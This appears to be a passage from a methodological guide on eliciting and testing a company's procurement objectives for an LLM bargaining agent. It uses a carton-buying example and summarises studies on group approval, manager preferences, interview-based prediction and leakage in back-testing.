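Here u₁ is the first member's utility from the deal, measured so that a value above zero favours approval. F converts a utility into a probability, usually with the logistic function F(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). G combines the probabilities. If everyone has to approve, G multiplies them. If any one member can approve alone, G is 1 minus the probability that all refuse. F⁻¹ turns the combined probability p back into a utility, ln(p / (1 − p)).

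The method assumes that members judge deals with random errors, as in the conditional logit, and that their errors are independent. It also assumes that the company's procedure can be written as a rule for combining probabilities.

The buyer's alternative, at €1.14 with 60 days to pay and delivery in 10 days, is worth 0.38 to purchasing, 0.40 to finance and 0.42 to production. The fast offer at €1.15 is worth 0.045, 0.005 and 0.145 more to them, respectively. We multiply these differences by 10 because the logit coefficients from the buyer's past awards added up to 10 over the full ranges. This assumes that all three managers choose equally consistently.

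| | Utility | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 0.45 | 61% |
| Finance | 0.05 | 51% |
| Production | 1.45 | 81% |
| All three must approve | −1.08 | 25% |
| Any one can approve | 3.29 | 96% |

Each of the three managers is more likely than not to approve the offer, but a company that needs all three signatures will probably reject it. The average of their utilities, 0.65, does not describe the outcome under either procedure.

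Csaszar and Eklund show that requiring unanimity makes a company behave roughly like its least enthusiastic member, and often more cautiously. In one of their examples, two members consider a bet that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. If both have to approve, the organisation values the bet the same as a certain loss of 2.5. If either can approve alone, it values the bet the same as a certain gain of 4.4. In a simulated contract with a supplier or employee, the organisation that needed unanimity also paid more, to reduce the risk of low output. Two companies whose managers have the same preferences could therefore have very different deal records if their approval rules differ, and a model that estimated weights from those records might wrongly infer that their objectives differ.

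The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for the carton company. If all three managers read the same summary of the offer, they will probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, all three would approve whenever the finance manager did, and the probability would be 51% instead of 25%. Csaszar and Eklund say the method can allow for related errors, but someone would have to estimate how closely the errors are related.

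The method combines choices, so it doesn't have to compare how much a deal matters to different people. But it requires information about how consistently each manager chooses, which interview answers alone don't provide. Csaszar and Eklund work out only the two procedures in the table and leave majority votes, vetoes and unequal voting power to later research. They suggest a laboratory test that would measure the members' utilities and check whether the group chooses as the method predicts, but they haven't run it.

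Even if the predictions are accurate, they describe what the company would do, which may not be what it should want. An agent that used −1.08 as its utility would refuse a deal that all three managers lean towards, only because each of the three could make a mistake. The method is better suited to predicting whether a deal will get its signatures. For the agent's utility function, including how it handles I-don't-know answers and ties, the company should make one person responsible for the weights and record the other managers' limits as constraints.

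### When a manager's interests differ from the company's

A manager may have interests that differ from the company's, such as a bonus, a lighter workload or a good relationship with a supplier. Economists call the company the principal and the manager its agent, meaning someone who acts on its behalf, not a software agent.

*What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?* (Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues, 2023) studied 933 public procurement officials from Finland and Germany, who reported having a lot of discretion and few financial incentives. Each official made six choices, each between two imaginary tender results that varied at random in price, promised quality, number of bids, the winner's reputation and region, and whether anyone had filed a legal complaint.

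The officials cared most about avoiding a winner they had already had a bad experience with. Avoiding an unexpectedly high price mattered about two-thirds as much to them. They cared much less about getting an unexpectedly low price, perhaps because they focus on preventing harm to their office. A carton manager with the same priorities who expected to pay €1.10 would strongly object to €1.14 but might not value €1.06 much more than €1.10. An agent that copied these preferences would have little reason to keep bargaining once it reached the expected price, even though every cent saved is worth the same to the company.

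Tukiainen and colleagues also found that the officials' own preferences largely matched what they saw as their office's interests. This is some evidence against assuming that managers generally work against their employers. But the same officials described both their own preferences and their office's interests. Also, only 7% of those invited in Germany completed the survey, compared with 30% in Finland. Managers in private companies may also have stronger incentives, for example if their bonus depends on savings.

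### Buying against the policy

A manager rewarded for savings may choose the lowest price when the policy is to consider the total cost, including late deliveries, defects and repairs. In the May tender, the carton buyer could have saved 3 cents per carton by accepting delivery five days later, but those five days were worth 4.2 cents. A manager who took the cheaper bid would have reported a saving and cost the company 1.2 cents per carton.

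Researchers call some of this behaviour maverick buying. Karjalainen and van Raaij, in *Factors Contributing to Different Forms of Maverick Buying*, use the term for buying outside a contract when the organisation has an established process. Scott, Burke and Szmerekovsky (2018), in *Do as I Do and Not as I Say*, extended it to managers who follow the process but choose by price. In their experiment, purchasing managers chose between suppliers in a simulated selection. The agreed purchasing framework was based on total cost, and managers were instructed not to choose mainly on price. The researchers used a conditional logit to estimate how much price influenced the managers' choices.

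Three characteristics of the managers were significantly correlated with how strongly they favoured low prices. The study's abstract doesn't specify the characteristics, the number of managers or the size of the effect. The result suggests that managers under the same framework differ in how strongly they favour low prices, but the abstract isn't enough to estimate what this would cost a company. The correlation also can't show whether a characteristic made managers ignore the framework or helped them notice a problem with it.

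An earlier dissertation, *Developing Input to “Best-Value” Vehicle Procurement Practice* (Scott, 2011), found a similar gap among people who buy buses and vans for American public transport agencies under a federal initiative to seek the best value. The buyers rated quality as the most important attribute of a supplier, and price wasn't in their top five. But price had the largest coefficient in a logit model of their choices. This doesn't prove that price mattered most, because the size of a coefficient depends on its attribute's units and range.

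### Disobedience or an outdated policy

Suppose the carton manager keeps choosing slow, cheap bids although the policy values a day of delivery at 0.83 cents. If the manager is chasing a savings bonus, the LLM should keep the policy's rate and ignore the manager's choices. But if the company has rented a bigger warehouse since it wrote the policy, so that a day is now worth only 0.3 cents, the manager's choices are a better guide than the policy.

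The costs that followed each purchase are the most useful evidence. The company can compare what it paid for storage, stopped packing lines and defective cartons after the manager followed the policy with what it paid after the manager departed from it. It has to use actual costs, because scoring the deals at 0.83 cents a day would assume the policy is right. The comparison is more reliable if the company chooses at random when the manager may depart from the policy, since managers may otherwise do so mainly in easy cases.

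*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) provides an example of such evidence from a car parts retailer whose managers could override a program's decisions. Overall, their overrides significantly reduced profits. But the managers did better than the program for products whose sales were still growing, and worse for mature and declining products. Banning every override would cost the retailer less than allowing them all, but it would give up the extra profit on growing products. A carton company might likewise find that its manager is right to buy slowly for routine orders but wrong to do so before the seasonal peak.

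Timing can also help show whether the policy is out of date. It probably is if every buyer started choosing slower deliveries in the month the new warehouse opened. If only the buyers with a savings bonus did so, and they stopped when the company changed the bonus, the policy is probably fine. The manager's notes also matter, since someone who openly recorded the reason and asked for approval was hardly disobeying. Neither explanation fits a manager who had never seen the policy, or whose company allows exceptions, as General Electric does.

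The LLM can collect this evidence and present it to whoever has the authority to change the policy. Until that person decides, the agent should use the written rate, and the record should show the manager's choices next to that rate as an unresolved disagreement.

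## Testing against managers' later choices

After the company chooses a set of weights, it can test them before an agent uses them to negotiate. The most direct test is to show the purchasing manager pairs of new offers and count how often the weights predict which one the manager picks. None of the studies below did this with purchasing managers. They cover moral dilemmas, heart transplants, home energy and simulated negotiations, so they are better evidence about how to run the test than about how well an extracted objective would predict a purchasing manager's choices.

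### Designing the test

The company should write down the weights, ranges and constraints before the test, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the answers. The offers must be new, so the test can't use the May award or anything else the interviewer discussed. The manager should choose without seeing which offer the weights favour, because seeing the prediction could influence the answer. Each question has to state the circumstances, since the manager's figure of 0.8 to 1 cent for a day of delivery applies only when there is at least a week of cartons in stock.

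Choosing the offers is harder than it looks. Suppose a program draws pairs of offers at random from the full ranges, and the manager always follows the true weights of 0.60 for price, 0.15 for payment and 0.25 for delivery. Three simple predictions would match the manager's choices roughly this often:

| Prediction based on | All pairs | Pairs with a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 | 92% | 89% |
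| The cheaper offer | 86% | 81% |
| Weights of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50 | 82% | 76% |

The weights in the bottom row are the ones that led an agent to accept a bad deal in an earlier example. They still predict 82% of the choices, which would probably please a company that looked at nothing else. The figure is that high partly because one offer is better on all three issues in a quarter of random pairs, and any weights predict those choices correctly. Always picking the cheaper offer predicts more of the choices and requires no interviews or documents.

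The test therefore needs three baselines: always choosing the cheaper offer, using equal weights, and using an LLM with knowledge of the packaging industry but no information from this company. If the extracted weights don't predict the managers' choices better than all three, the test has detected no benefit from the extraction.

It also needs enough choices. If the weights predict 80% of 40 choices, the usual margin of error is

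1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40) = 0.124

or about 12 points either way. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 68% to 92%, a range that covers every figure in the table. Four times as many choices would halve the margin, but few managers will sit through 160 questions about cartons.

Comparing two predictions on the same choices is more efficient. Suppose the extracted weights are right on 32 of the 40 choices and the cheaper-offer rule on 29. They might disagree on only nine choices, with the weights right on six and the rule on three. If both were equally good, the weights would do at least that well about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the weights are better. A company could instead fill the test with pairs on which the two predictions disagree, so that all 40 choices help show which is better. Scores on this test would be lower than in everyday use, so the company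 shouldn't quote them as the agent's general accuracy.

Managers aren't perfectly consistent. To measure this, the tester can repeat some of the questions a week or two later, in a different order. Suppose the manager slips at random on one choice in ten. The two answers to a question then match when both are right or both are slips, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Perfect weights would predict 90% of the manager's answers. So if a manager repeats only 82% of earlier choices, a score in the high eighties is close to the best that any method could get.

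The tester can gauge how much a wrong prediction matters by asking the manager, after each choice, how far the price of the rejected offer would have to fall before they would take it. The error matters a lot if the answer is four cents but hardly at all if it is a tenth of a cent.

### The one-hour interview study

Su, Liu and Hu (2026) used several of these safeguards in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, a study of moral and personal decisions. An LLM interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions about things such as their values, fears and ways of coping with stress, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers, and wrote a summary. Each person then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans.

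Su and colleagues then had GPT-5 predict each person's answers from different parts of the interview. They compared its accuracy with two baselines: GPT-5 with no information about the person, and always predicting the most common answer among the other participants.

| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 40.7% |
| Full transcript | 40.0% |
| Ten main questions | 39.5% |
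| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

An hour of interviewing improved the predictions by less than one percentage point. Given the margin of error, the full transcript could have made the predictions anywhere from about two points worse to four points better. The tailored follow-up questions didn't help noticeably either. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed questions, accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed questions.

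To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice questions. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the other options. It attributed the rest to errors by GPT-5, which had overlooked a relevant passage (about 4%), failed to combine several passages (another 4%), or drawn the wrong conclusion from the right passage (7%). A second model, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, found no distinguishing evidence in 90.5% of the wrong predictions. No person checked either model's labels.

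Claude found relevant evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of the wrong ones. Because an auditor who knows the right answer can find evidence for it in hindsight, Su and colleagues had Claude reread the transcripts without the answers or predictions. It then found relevant evidence for 52% of all the combinations of person and question, but most of that evidence showed a general disposition. For only 9 of the 782 combinations did it find an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the question.

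Even when Claude found such evidence, the option it considered most likely matched the person's actual answer 35% of the time, while guessing the most common answer would have been right 48% of the time. GPT-5 is more than a year old, but this result suggests that a newer model wouldn't have done much better with the same transcripts. A company investigating why its own extraction failed should likewise hide the manager's choices from the auditor.

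The transcripts did contain information about personality. GPT-5 made two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular but crude classification. One of the two was right for 54% of people with the follow-up questions included, compared with 33% without them. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not how people decide.

The dilemmas may be part of the problem. Five pairs of questions posed the same trade-off in two different settings, and participants took the same side in both only 33% of the time. Random answers would have matched about 29% of the time. The settings may have mattered to participants, or participants may have had no firm view. Either way, a model can hardly learn a stable rule from an interview if the person doesn't apply one. Su and colleagues didn't repeat any question word for word, so we can't tell how accurate a model could have been.

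### Why purchasing may be different

Choices in purchasing may be more consistent than choices in dilemmas, but Su and colleagues didn't test purchasing choices. A carton manager has chosen between suppliers many times and can remember how those choices turned out. Suppliers' offers also differ on a few measurable issues, whereas readers may interpret the differences between a dilemma's options in different ways.

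The interview questions were also only loosely related to the decisions. A purchasing interview in the same style would ask what kind of negotiator the manager is, and an answer such as "firm but fair" would be consistent with almost any weight the manager might place on delivery. The interview described earlier asks about actual bids instead.

Su and colleagues similarly recommend short scenarios with the same structure as the decisions to be predicted, including a forced trade-off under a stated constraint, and questions about what people have done rather than what they believe in. Their four fixed questions already did this in part. One asked about a time when money, time or other people's expectations had forced a compromise. GPT-5 cited answers to these questions more often than answers to the tailored follow-ups, but its predictions were no more accurate. Asking about decisions in general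 may not be enough, so the questions may have to involve the same issues, in similar amounts, as the later choices.

### The heart-transplant study

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict how people would trade off six results of the American system for allocating donor hearts, and asked them about these choices directly. The results included the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups and the distance each heart travels.

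The 26 participants came from academic communities. A program showed each participant two sets of results at a time. One set might have more years of life gained per heart but fewer transplants for people from poor areas. Participants chose a set or said the two were too close to call. Up to 30 comparisons narrowed the range of possible weights, much like the questions to the carton manager in an earlier section. If the range was still too wide, further comparisons ruled out more of the remaining weights until the estimate was within a fixed margin. The whole process took about 40 comparisons on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

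Each participant then made ten more choices between randomly generated results. The weighted sum predicted 75.8% of them, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". Many of the misses were near-ties, and agreement rose to 91.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues ignored any miss where the two utilities differed by no more than 0.1. That allowance is generous, since 0.1 in utility is worth 3.3 cents a carton on the carton buyer's scale.

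Half of the participants had also explained some of their choices in writing, which allowed a comparison with LLMs. The LLMs weren't restricted to a weighted sum, so they could in principle pick up conditions and exceptions from the explanations.

| Prediction for the 13 people who gave explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 82.3% |
| Best LLM, given the choices, explanations and weights | 79.2% |
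| Best LLM, given the choices and explanations only | 73.1% |

Of the 130 choices made by thirteen people, the weighted sum predicted about 107 correctly and the best LLM method about 103. That difference is too small to show that the weighted sum is better. Still, each of the three LLMs did better with the weights than without them, and none did better than the weights alone. Using an LLM only for close calls didn't help either. For the carton buyer, these results support having the manager make choices, calculating the weights with ordinary software, and using the manager's explanations to find conditions such as a full warehouse.

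The difference between the 82% and Su and colleagues' 40% shouldn't all be credited to better questions. The transplant choices had two main answers, while most of the dilemmas had four, and random pairs include some easy ones. The comparison was also only with LLMs, not with a fixed rule such as the average participant's weights. Such a rule might have predicted many of the participants' choices without asking them anything, because on average they put almost two-thirds of the weight on years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. The results also exclude people who gave up partway, after about eight comparisons on average, and busy managers might well give up too.

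Zilberstein and colleagues then designed an allocation policy using the average weights. In a simulation with real patient records, it achieved 95% of the best possible utility, compared with 66% for the current policy. Both percentages assume that the weights are right. A carton agent can likewise score well on its own utility function without serving the buyer, so the choices used to test it have to come from a person.

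### A manager's approval

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, gives reasons to distrust managers' answers when they are asked whether a summary of the objectives is right, although asking is much quicker than testing against their later choices. In the study, twelve people in the UK helped design an LLM agent to represent them in decisions about home energy, such as whether to accept limits on power use in return for a lower bill.

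GPT-5 drafted a description of each participant from their survey answers. In an interview of about an hour, each participant corrected the draft, answered three test scenarios and read their agent's answers to them. If the answers differed much, Fell updated the description with the participant's comments and ran the test again. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

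Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, and one somewhat agreed. In the new scenarios, some agents took the same side as their person every time, while at least one took the wrong side almost every time. The agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did, and the agents gave strong opinions more often than people did. Whenever a person and their agent disagreed about a proposal to slow down electric car charging, the agent supported it. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, which hadn't come up in the interviews.

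The agents did best on questions where most people agreed, which are the questions where a description of the individual matters least. Looking at a single agent would not have revealed this. The carton test has the same problem without baselines, because most of the choices are easy and even bad weights predict them correctly.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes of the overtrust. The participants had seen only a few tests, and any bad result had led to a correction, so most finished with a success. People also tend to accept vague descriptions as personal, which psychologists call the Barnum effect, and to overvalue things they helped make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer because it sounded more considerate or better argued than their own, and a few changed their minds to match it.

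The study had only 12 participants, so it can't show how common any of this is, and Fell uses the numbers only as illustrations. Most of the participants were also unfamiliar with home energy. Fell points out that people's answers on unfamiliar topics can change from one day to the next, so some of the mismatches may not have been errors by the agents. Purchasing managers probably have firmer views on products they buy regularly, such as cartons.

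The same causes could also apply in purchasing. Suppose the summary reads, "You look for a good price but will pay extra for fast delivery when stocks are low." The carton manager would surely approve it, but so would nearly every other carton buyer, however they weigh price against delivery speed. The manager has also just spent an hour helping to write it, and may change as little as the professionals in Song and colleagues' study did.

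Reading the agent's specific choice back to the manager, as recommended for the end of the interview, makes mistakes easier to notice. But if the manager agrees, we don't know whether the prediction was right or just persuaded the manager. In a test, the manager should therefore choose before seeing the agent's choice. The company can then discuss any differences with the manager, as long as it tests any corrected weights on new offers.

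### Preferences that shift during bargaining

A set of weights can pass this test and then fail it a few days later because the manager has negotiated in between. Rangaswamy and Shell (1997), in *Using Computers to Realize Joint Gains in Negotiations*, ran into this problem with their program, Negotiation Assistant, which helped people analyse their preferences before a simulated sale and score each offer against them. The program worked well during the bargaining. Of the 68 pairs who used it, 29 found a deal that took advantage of the differences between their priorities, compared with 4 of the 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email.

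After a deal, the program used the same preferences to suggest a second agreement. This worked less well. Yang and Nyarko report that 14 pairs with room for improvement reached this stage, but only six reopened their deal and three improved it. As mentioned earlier, participants in this study said that their preferences had shifted. They also disliked bargaining again, which would have discouraged some of them even if their preferences had stayed the same.

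Gimpel looked for the shift more directly in a 2005 experiment, reported in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*. Students negotiated the rent of a flat with a software landlord, whose offers always included a lift for one group and never did for another. A second landlord then offered everyone the same contract, and the students stated how much lower the rent would have to be for them to give up the lift. Those who had been offered a lift in the first negotiation wanted a reduction more than two and a half times as large as those who hadn't. Two further groups showed the same pattern with a balcony.

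Gimpel explains this by the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once it feels like one's own. The evidence is weak because the experiment had 42 usable participants in four groups. The average value of the lift differed by even more between the two balcony groups, although the landlord had treated the lift the same way in both. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it shows how much the answers varied.

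A study of face-to-face bargaining offers some support. In *Dynamic Valuation*, Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004) had people negotiate a student loan as either the student or the loan officer. Participants came to like proposals more after making or accepting them. Loan officers, but not students, also liked proposals less when the other side had made them.

A mismatch with managers' later choices doesn't always mean that their preferences have shifted. Gimpel cites Vetschera's analysis of thousands of negotiations on an online system called Inspire, in which about a quarter of negotiators acted against the utility functions they had given beforehand. Their preferences may have changed, or the system may have measured them badly.

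To tell whether a negotiation changed the carton manager's choices or the manager just answers inconsistently, the tester can ask the same questions before and after a negotiation, and before and after a period without one. If the manager repeats 90% of the choices after the period without a negotiation but only 70% after the negotiation, the negotiation probably caused the drop. With 40 repeated choices of each kind, a drop of that size would be just large enough to be statistically significant. If the manager is equally inconsistent in both cases, the problem lies in the questions or in the manager's attention.

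A third round a few weeks later would show whether the shift lasts, which would help the company decide which answers its agent should follow. Suppose a supplier first offers cartons at €1.12 with delivery in 5 days, then changes this to €1.08 with delivery in 8 days. At the true rate, the three lost days are worth 2.5 cents a carton, so the second offer is better by 1.5 cents. A manager who has begun to count on five-day delivery might refuse it. If the manager would accept the same offer a month later, the agent should keep the earlier weights.

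The manager may also have learned something during the negotiation, for instance that the packing line will run out of cartons in six days. In that case the later answer is right, and the agent should stop using the old weights for this order. The tester should therefore ask why whenever an answer changes and record any new fact with its date.

Gimpel advises systems to ask about preferences again before proposing improvements to a deal that has already been made. When a bargaining agent rechecks a manager's most important answers before committing the company, the manager should answer without seeing the agent's proposed deal. Asking afterwards whether the deal was good is a poor substitute, because people tend to think better of a deal once they have accepted it.

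## Testing against past transactions

The extracted objectives can also be tested against a company's own records. The tester has an LLM extract objectives from older records, then counts how often they predict what the company did next. This test takes none of the manager's time and uses decisions that involved real money. None of the studies below ran it on objectives from an LLM. They looked at how managers choose suppliers, mostly in experiments, so they are more useful for interpreting a wrong prediction than for estimating how often one will occur.

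### Splitting the records by date

The tester chooses a cut-off date and gives the LLM only what the company had on file by then. With a cut-off of 30 April 2026, the carton buyer's LLM could read the policy that took effect on 1 March and all the earlier contracts and bids. The tester records the resulting weights, constraints and reservation value, then compares the decisions they predict with the decisions that followed. Suppose the buyer made four such decisions, all with 60 days to pay. When the two final offers arrived, the buyer's alternative was €1.14 with delivery in 10 days.

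| Later decision | What the buyer did | True weights | Weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.13 in 7 days or €1.10 in 12 | Chose 7 days | Right | Wrong |
| €1.14 in 8 days or €1.10 in 12 | Chose 12 days | Right | Right |
| Final offer of €1.12 in 10 days | Accepted | Right | Right |
| Final offer of €1.16 in 10 days | Refused | Right | Right |

The weights in the last column are the faulty ones from the start of the carton example, which undervalue delivery. They still predict three of the four decisions, but so does a rule of always choosing the lower price. The two final offers differ from the alternative only in price, so they test the reservation price but can't reveal the error in the weights.

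The tester should score awards, acceptances and refusals separately, because an overall score tends to hide mistakes on refusals. If a company accepted 45 of 50 final offers, a program that accepts every offer would match the company's decision 90% of the time, but it would be useless for negotiating because it would never refuse one.

Each prediction needs the facts as they stood on the day of the transaction, including the eligible bids, the best rival offer and the rules in force. A 30-day payment term violated the carton buyer's old guide in February but complied with the new policy in March, so a single fixed constraint would be wrong for one of those months.

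Renewals also need a separate score, because a program can predict the terms of a simple renewal by copying last year's contract, without knowing anything about the buyer's priorities. A company with few records can move the cut-off forward a quarter at a time and repeat the extraction. It can then use most decisions first to test the LLM's predictions and later as evidence for new extractions, and the LLM never uses later records to predict earlier decisions.

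### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a prediction uses information that nobody had when the company made the decision. In the simplest case, the tester uses the same contracts to extract the objectives and to test them. A program that only looked up each contract in the file would then score 100%, but it could not predict the company's decisions on a new contract.

An LLM can inflate its score less obviously by finding reasons for decisions that had none. Suppose ten awards were really coin tosses between equally good bids, and the LLM considers fifty possible explanations, such as a preference for local suppliers or for bids that arrived early. Each explanation has a 5.5% chance of matching at least eight of the ten awards by luck. If the explanations are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

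1 − (1 − 0.055)⁵⁰ = 0.94

An LLM that kept whichever explanation best fit the awards it had read would almost certainly score 80% or more on those awards, but about 50% on new ones.

Filtering documents by date removes award notes and later complaints about jammed cartons, but the remaining records can still reveal the outcome. An approval email from the day before the award may already name the winner. If the company assigns supplier numbers only to firms it buys from, the LLM could identify the winners by their numbers. A database that keeps only each supplier's latest rating is also risky, because the rating may reflect how the supplier performed after it won.

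Interviews are harder to test against past transactions. Even if the tester leaves out the awards the manager discussed, the manager's other answers may draw on what they learned from later purchases. The tester can use past transactions to check what the LLM extracted from documents, but a fair test of the interview requires decisions made after it.

The LLM's training data may also include events from after the transaction, such as a rise in the price of cardboard or the published winner of a public tender. Removing names and dates helps a little, but testing on decisions made after the model's training ended is safer.

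### Ratings and experimental choices

The test may show that the manager's awards follow price much more closely than the interview suggested. Researchers have reported gaps of this kind since the 1990s. In the best-known example, *An analysis of the supplier selection process*, Verma and Pullman (1998) asked managers to rate the importance of cost, quality, lead time, on-time delivery and flexibility, then had them choose between suppliers in an experiment.

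In *Supplier selection criteria* (Chen, Paiva and colleagues, 2020), managers rated quality as most important but chose largely on cost and then delivery, with quality third. The managers didn't buy anything, so both their ratings and their choices were stated preferences. The gap is therefore between two ways of asking managers what they prefer, not between what they say and what they buy.

Scott's study of American transport agencies supports part of this result. Buyers rated quality highest, but price had the largest coefficient in a model of their choices. According to the *2012 research digest* (2012) from UGPTI, the transport institute that published the study, there were 327 participants from 278 agencies, and their choices also came from an experiment. Quality came second in those choices and delivery last of the five attributes, which differs from Verma and Pullman's order.

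*Supplier selection in emerging market economies* (Manucharyan, 2020) reports a larger difference between ratings and choices in a survey of 163 executives at carmakers and consumer goods companies in Poland and India. The executives rated 27 attributes from 1 to 5, then answered 16 questions by choosing one of two imaginary suppliers or neither. The table shows the averages for six groups of attributes. The last column is the average absolute value of the coefficients in a choice model.

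| Group | Average rating | Average effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| Product range and features | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| Quality | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| Cost | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| Business performance | 3.2 | 0.39 |
| Delivery | 3.1 | 1.53 |

Service came first in the ratings and last in the choices, while delivery was the reverse. Quality was third and cost fourth in both. The survey therefore confirms that ratings can be a poor guide to choices, but it did not reproduce the gap between quality and cost.

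The grouping affects these results. Minor items in the cost group, such as promotions and how detailed the supplier's price breakdown is, lower its average. Purchase price alone had an effect of 1.53, the same as the delivery average. The ratings were also close together. The executives are very unlikely to have weighed all 27 attributes in every question, and may have based their choices on a few that stood out.

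Other experiments don't show a general preference for low prices either. Chen and colleagues cite *Chinese purchasing managers' preferences and trade-offs in supplier selection and performance evaluation* (1996), in which quality and delivery influenced the managers' choices more than price did. They also cite a 2001 study in which IT managers chose computer suppliers mainly on product range and quality. If a manager talks about quality, an LLM shouldn't infer that the manager secretly cares most about price.

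### One manufacturer's records

In another paper, *How do managers actually choose suppliers?*, Manucharyan (2020) studied real purchases using ten years of procurement records from a Polish maker of electrical equipment, and filled in details with interviews. The data cover 1,253 suppliers considered by 57 decision-makers, each an individual or a project team. The company selected 45.5% of the suppliers. Manucharyan also examined 330 regular suppliers and found that the company replaced 35.2% of them within five years.

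The records rate each supplier as low, average or high on five attributes. The table shows how much a high rating changed the probability of each outcome, compared with a low one.

| Attribute | Selecting the supplier | Replacing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +55 points | −14 points* |
| Reliability | +48 points | −65 points |
| Cost | −22 points | −5 points* |
| Quality | +17 points | −32 points |
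| Attitude and professionalism | −4 points* | −23 points |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Manucharyan calls the model a logit, but the coefficients make sense only as direct changes in probability, which is how the table presents them. As logit coefficients, they would give even the worst possible supplier a 44% chance of selection, but the company selected only 2.5% of the 161 suppliers with low delivery ratings and high costs.

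Cost mattered more than quality when the company first selected a supplier, much as in Verma and Pullman's experiment. When it decided whether to replace a supplier, quality mattered and cost made no clear difference. Manucharyan suggests that the company had already accepted the price, whereas bad experiences with quality or service built up over time. An LLM that mixed new awards with renewals would average two different sets of priorities, which is another reason to score awards and renewals separately.

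The study can't show whether these managers misjudged their priorities, because it doesn't compare their choices with importance ratings from the same people. It also can't provide trade-off rates, because most of the original numbers were grouped into three categories for confidentiality. A high cost might be 2% or 20% above a low one. The records also don't link each winner to the rival bids.

Leakage is another possible problem, because some of the ratings may reflect the outcome they were supposed to explain. The delivery rating includes whether the supplier met its due dates, and the reliability rating includes how durable its products were. A company learns much of this after it buys, and the description of the data doesn't give dates for the ratings.

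A decision tree built from the same records classified 84.1% of the suppliers correctly, compared with 54.5% for predicting that the company would reject everyone. For replacements, the tree was right 70.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 64.8% for predicting no change. Manucharyan appears to have tested the trees on the same suppliers used to build them, which would inflate these figures. The inflation is probably modest because there were so many suppliers and only a few branches, but a test on later years would have shown whether it was.

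### What a gap can mean

Managers may be wrong about their own priorities. Before concluding this about the carton manager, the tester should check whether the options let the manager act on the stated priority at all.

Suppose the manager says that quality matters most, meaning cartons that never jam the packing machine. Two suppliers make such cartons and offer the same payment term and delivery time, but one charges €1.08 and the other €1.10. The manager takes the cheaper bid and does the same in every similar tender. Price alone then explains all the awards, because the competing bids never differed in quality.

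In the choice model from the section on deal records, the value of quality is the same for both bids, so it cancels out. The cheaper bid has a 65% chance of winning whether the manager would pay nothing, two cents or ten cents for cartons that don't jam. Because the awards are consistent with any of these values, they can't be used to show that the manager's answer is wrong.

Purchasing procedures often create this situation on purpose. Stilger, Siderius and van Raaij explain that only qualified suppliers reach the final selection, where a good price can make up for a lower quality score. In the experiment in *Understanding trade-offs in the supplier selection process* (van der Rhee, Verma and Plaschka, 2009), managers chose between suppliers on the condition that quality was acceptable. De Boer points out in *Procedural rationality in supplier selection* that research on supplier selection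 usually takes the initial list of suppliers and the stages for narrowing it as given. A tester who also takes them as given may miss the stage at which quality mattered.

The carton company's files might still contain a bid of €1.07 from a supplier whose cartons jam. If the manager was free to accept it but chose a bid of €1.08, cartons that don't jam are worth at least a cent more to the manager. If a rule excluded the supplier, the choice shows a constraint but not how much the manager would pay for quality.

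Manucharyan explains the Polish results similarly, suggesting that suppliers have become alike on cost and quality and that companies use both for screening. The data only partly fit this explanation. Among suppliers with high delivery and average reliability ratings, the company selected 82.6% of those with low or average quality, so it evidently didn't require high quality, although it may have required average quality.

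Verma and Pullman included quality as an attribute in their choice experiment, so equal quality can't fully explain their result. The size of the differences between options may also matter. Suppose an experiment offers the carton manager prices from €1.00 to €1.20 but deliveries in either 9 or 10 days. With the true weights, the full price range is worth 0.60 and the extra day 0.025, so delivery accounts for only 4% of the combined total. If deliveries range from 5 to 15 days, its share rises to 29%, even though the manager's priorities are the same.

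The tester should therefore compare trade-off rates instead of ratings. If the manager says that a day is worth two cents but repeatedly turns down faster bids that cost only one cent more per day saved, the choices really do conflict with the stated rate. The manager may have misjudged the value of a day, or may have had a reason that isn't in the table.

### When agreement is misleading

Extracted objectives can also predict the company's decisions well and still be wrong, because they reproduce whatever shaped those decisions.

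Habit is one possibility. Chen and colleagues describe how a close relationship with a supplier can discourage a buyer from looking for alternatives. Manucharyan cites a 2006 experiment by Li and colleagues that compared managers' existing suppliers with imaginary rivals and found that the managers were reluctant to switch. Suppose the carton buyer has renewed with the same supplier for five years because nobody wanted to do the paperwork for a switch. An LLM might wrongly infer that the company values loyalty and still correctly predict the sixth renewal.

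Some reluctance is sensible, since changing suppliers costs money. The interviewer can ask what a switch would cost in testing, paperwork and machine adjustments. If it would cost half a cent a carton but the buyer has been turning down savings of three cents, most of the apparent loyalty is probably habit.

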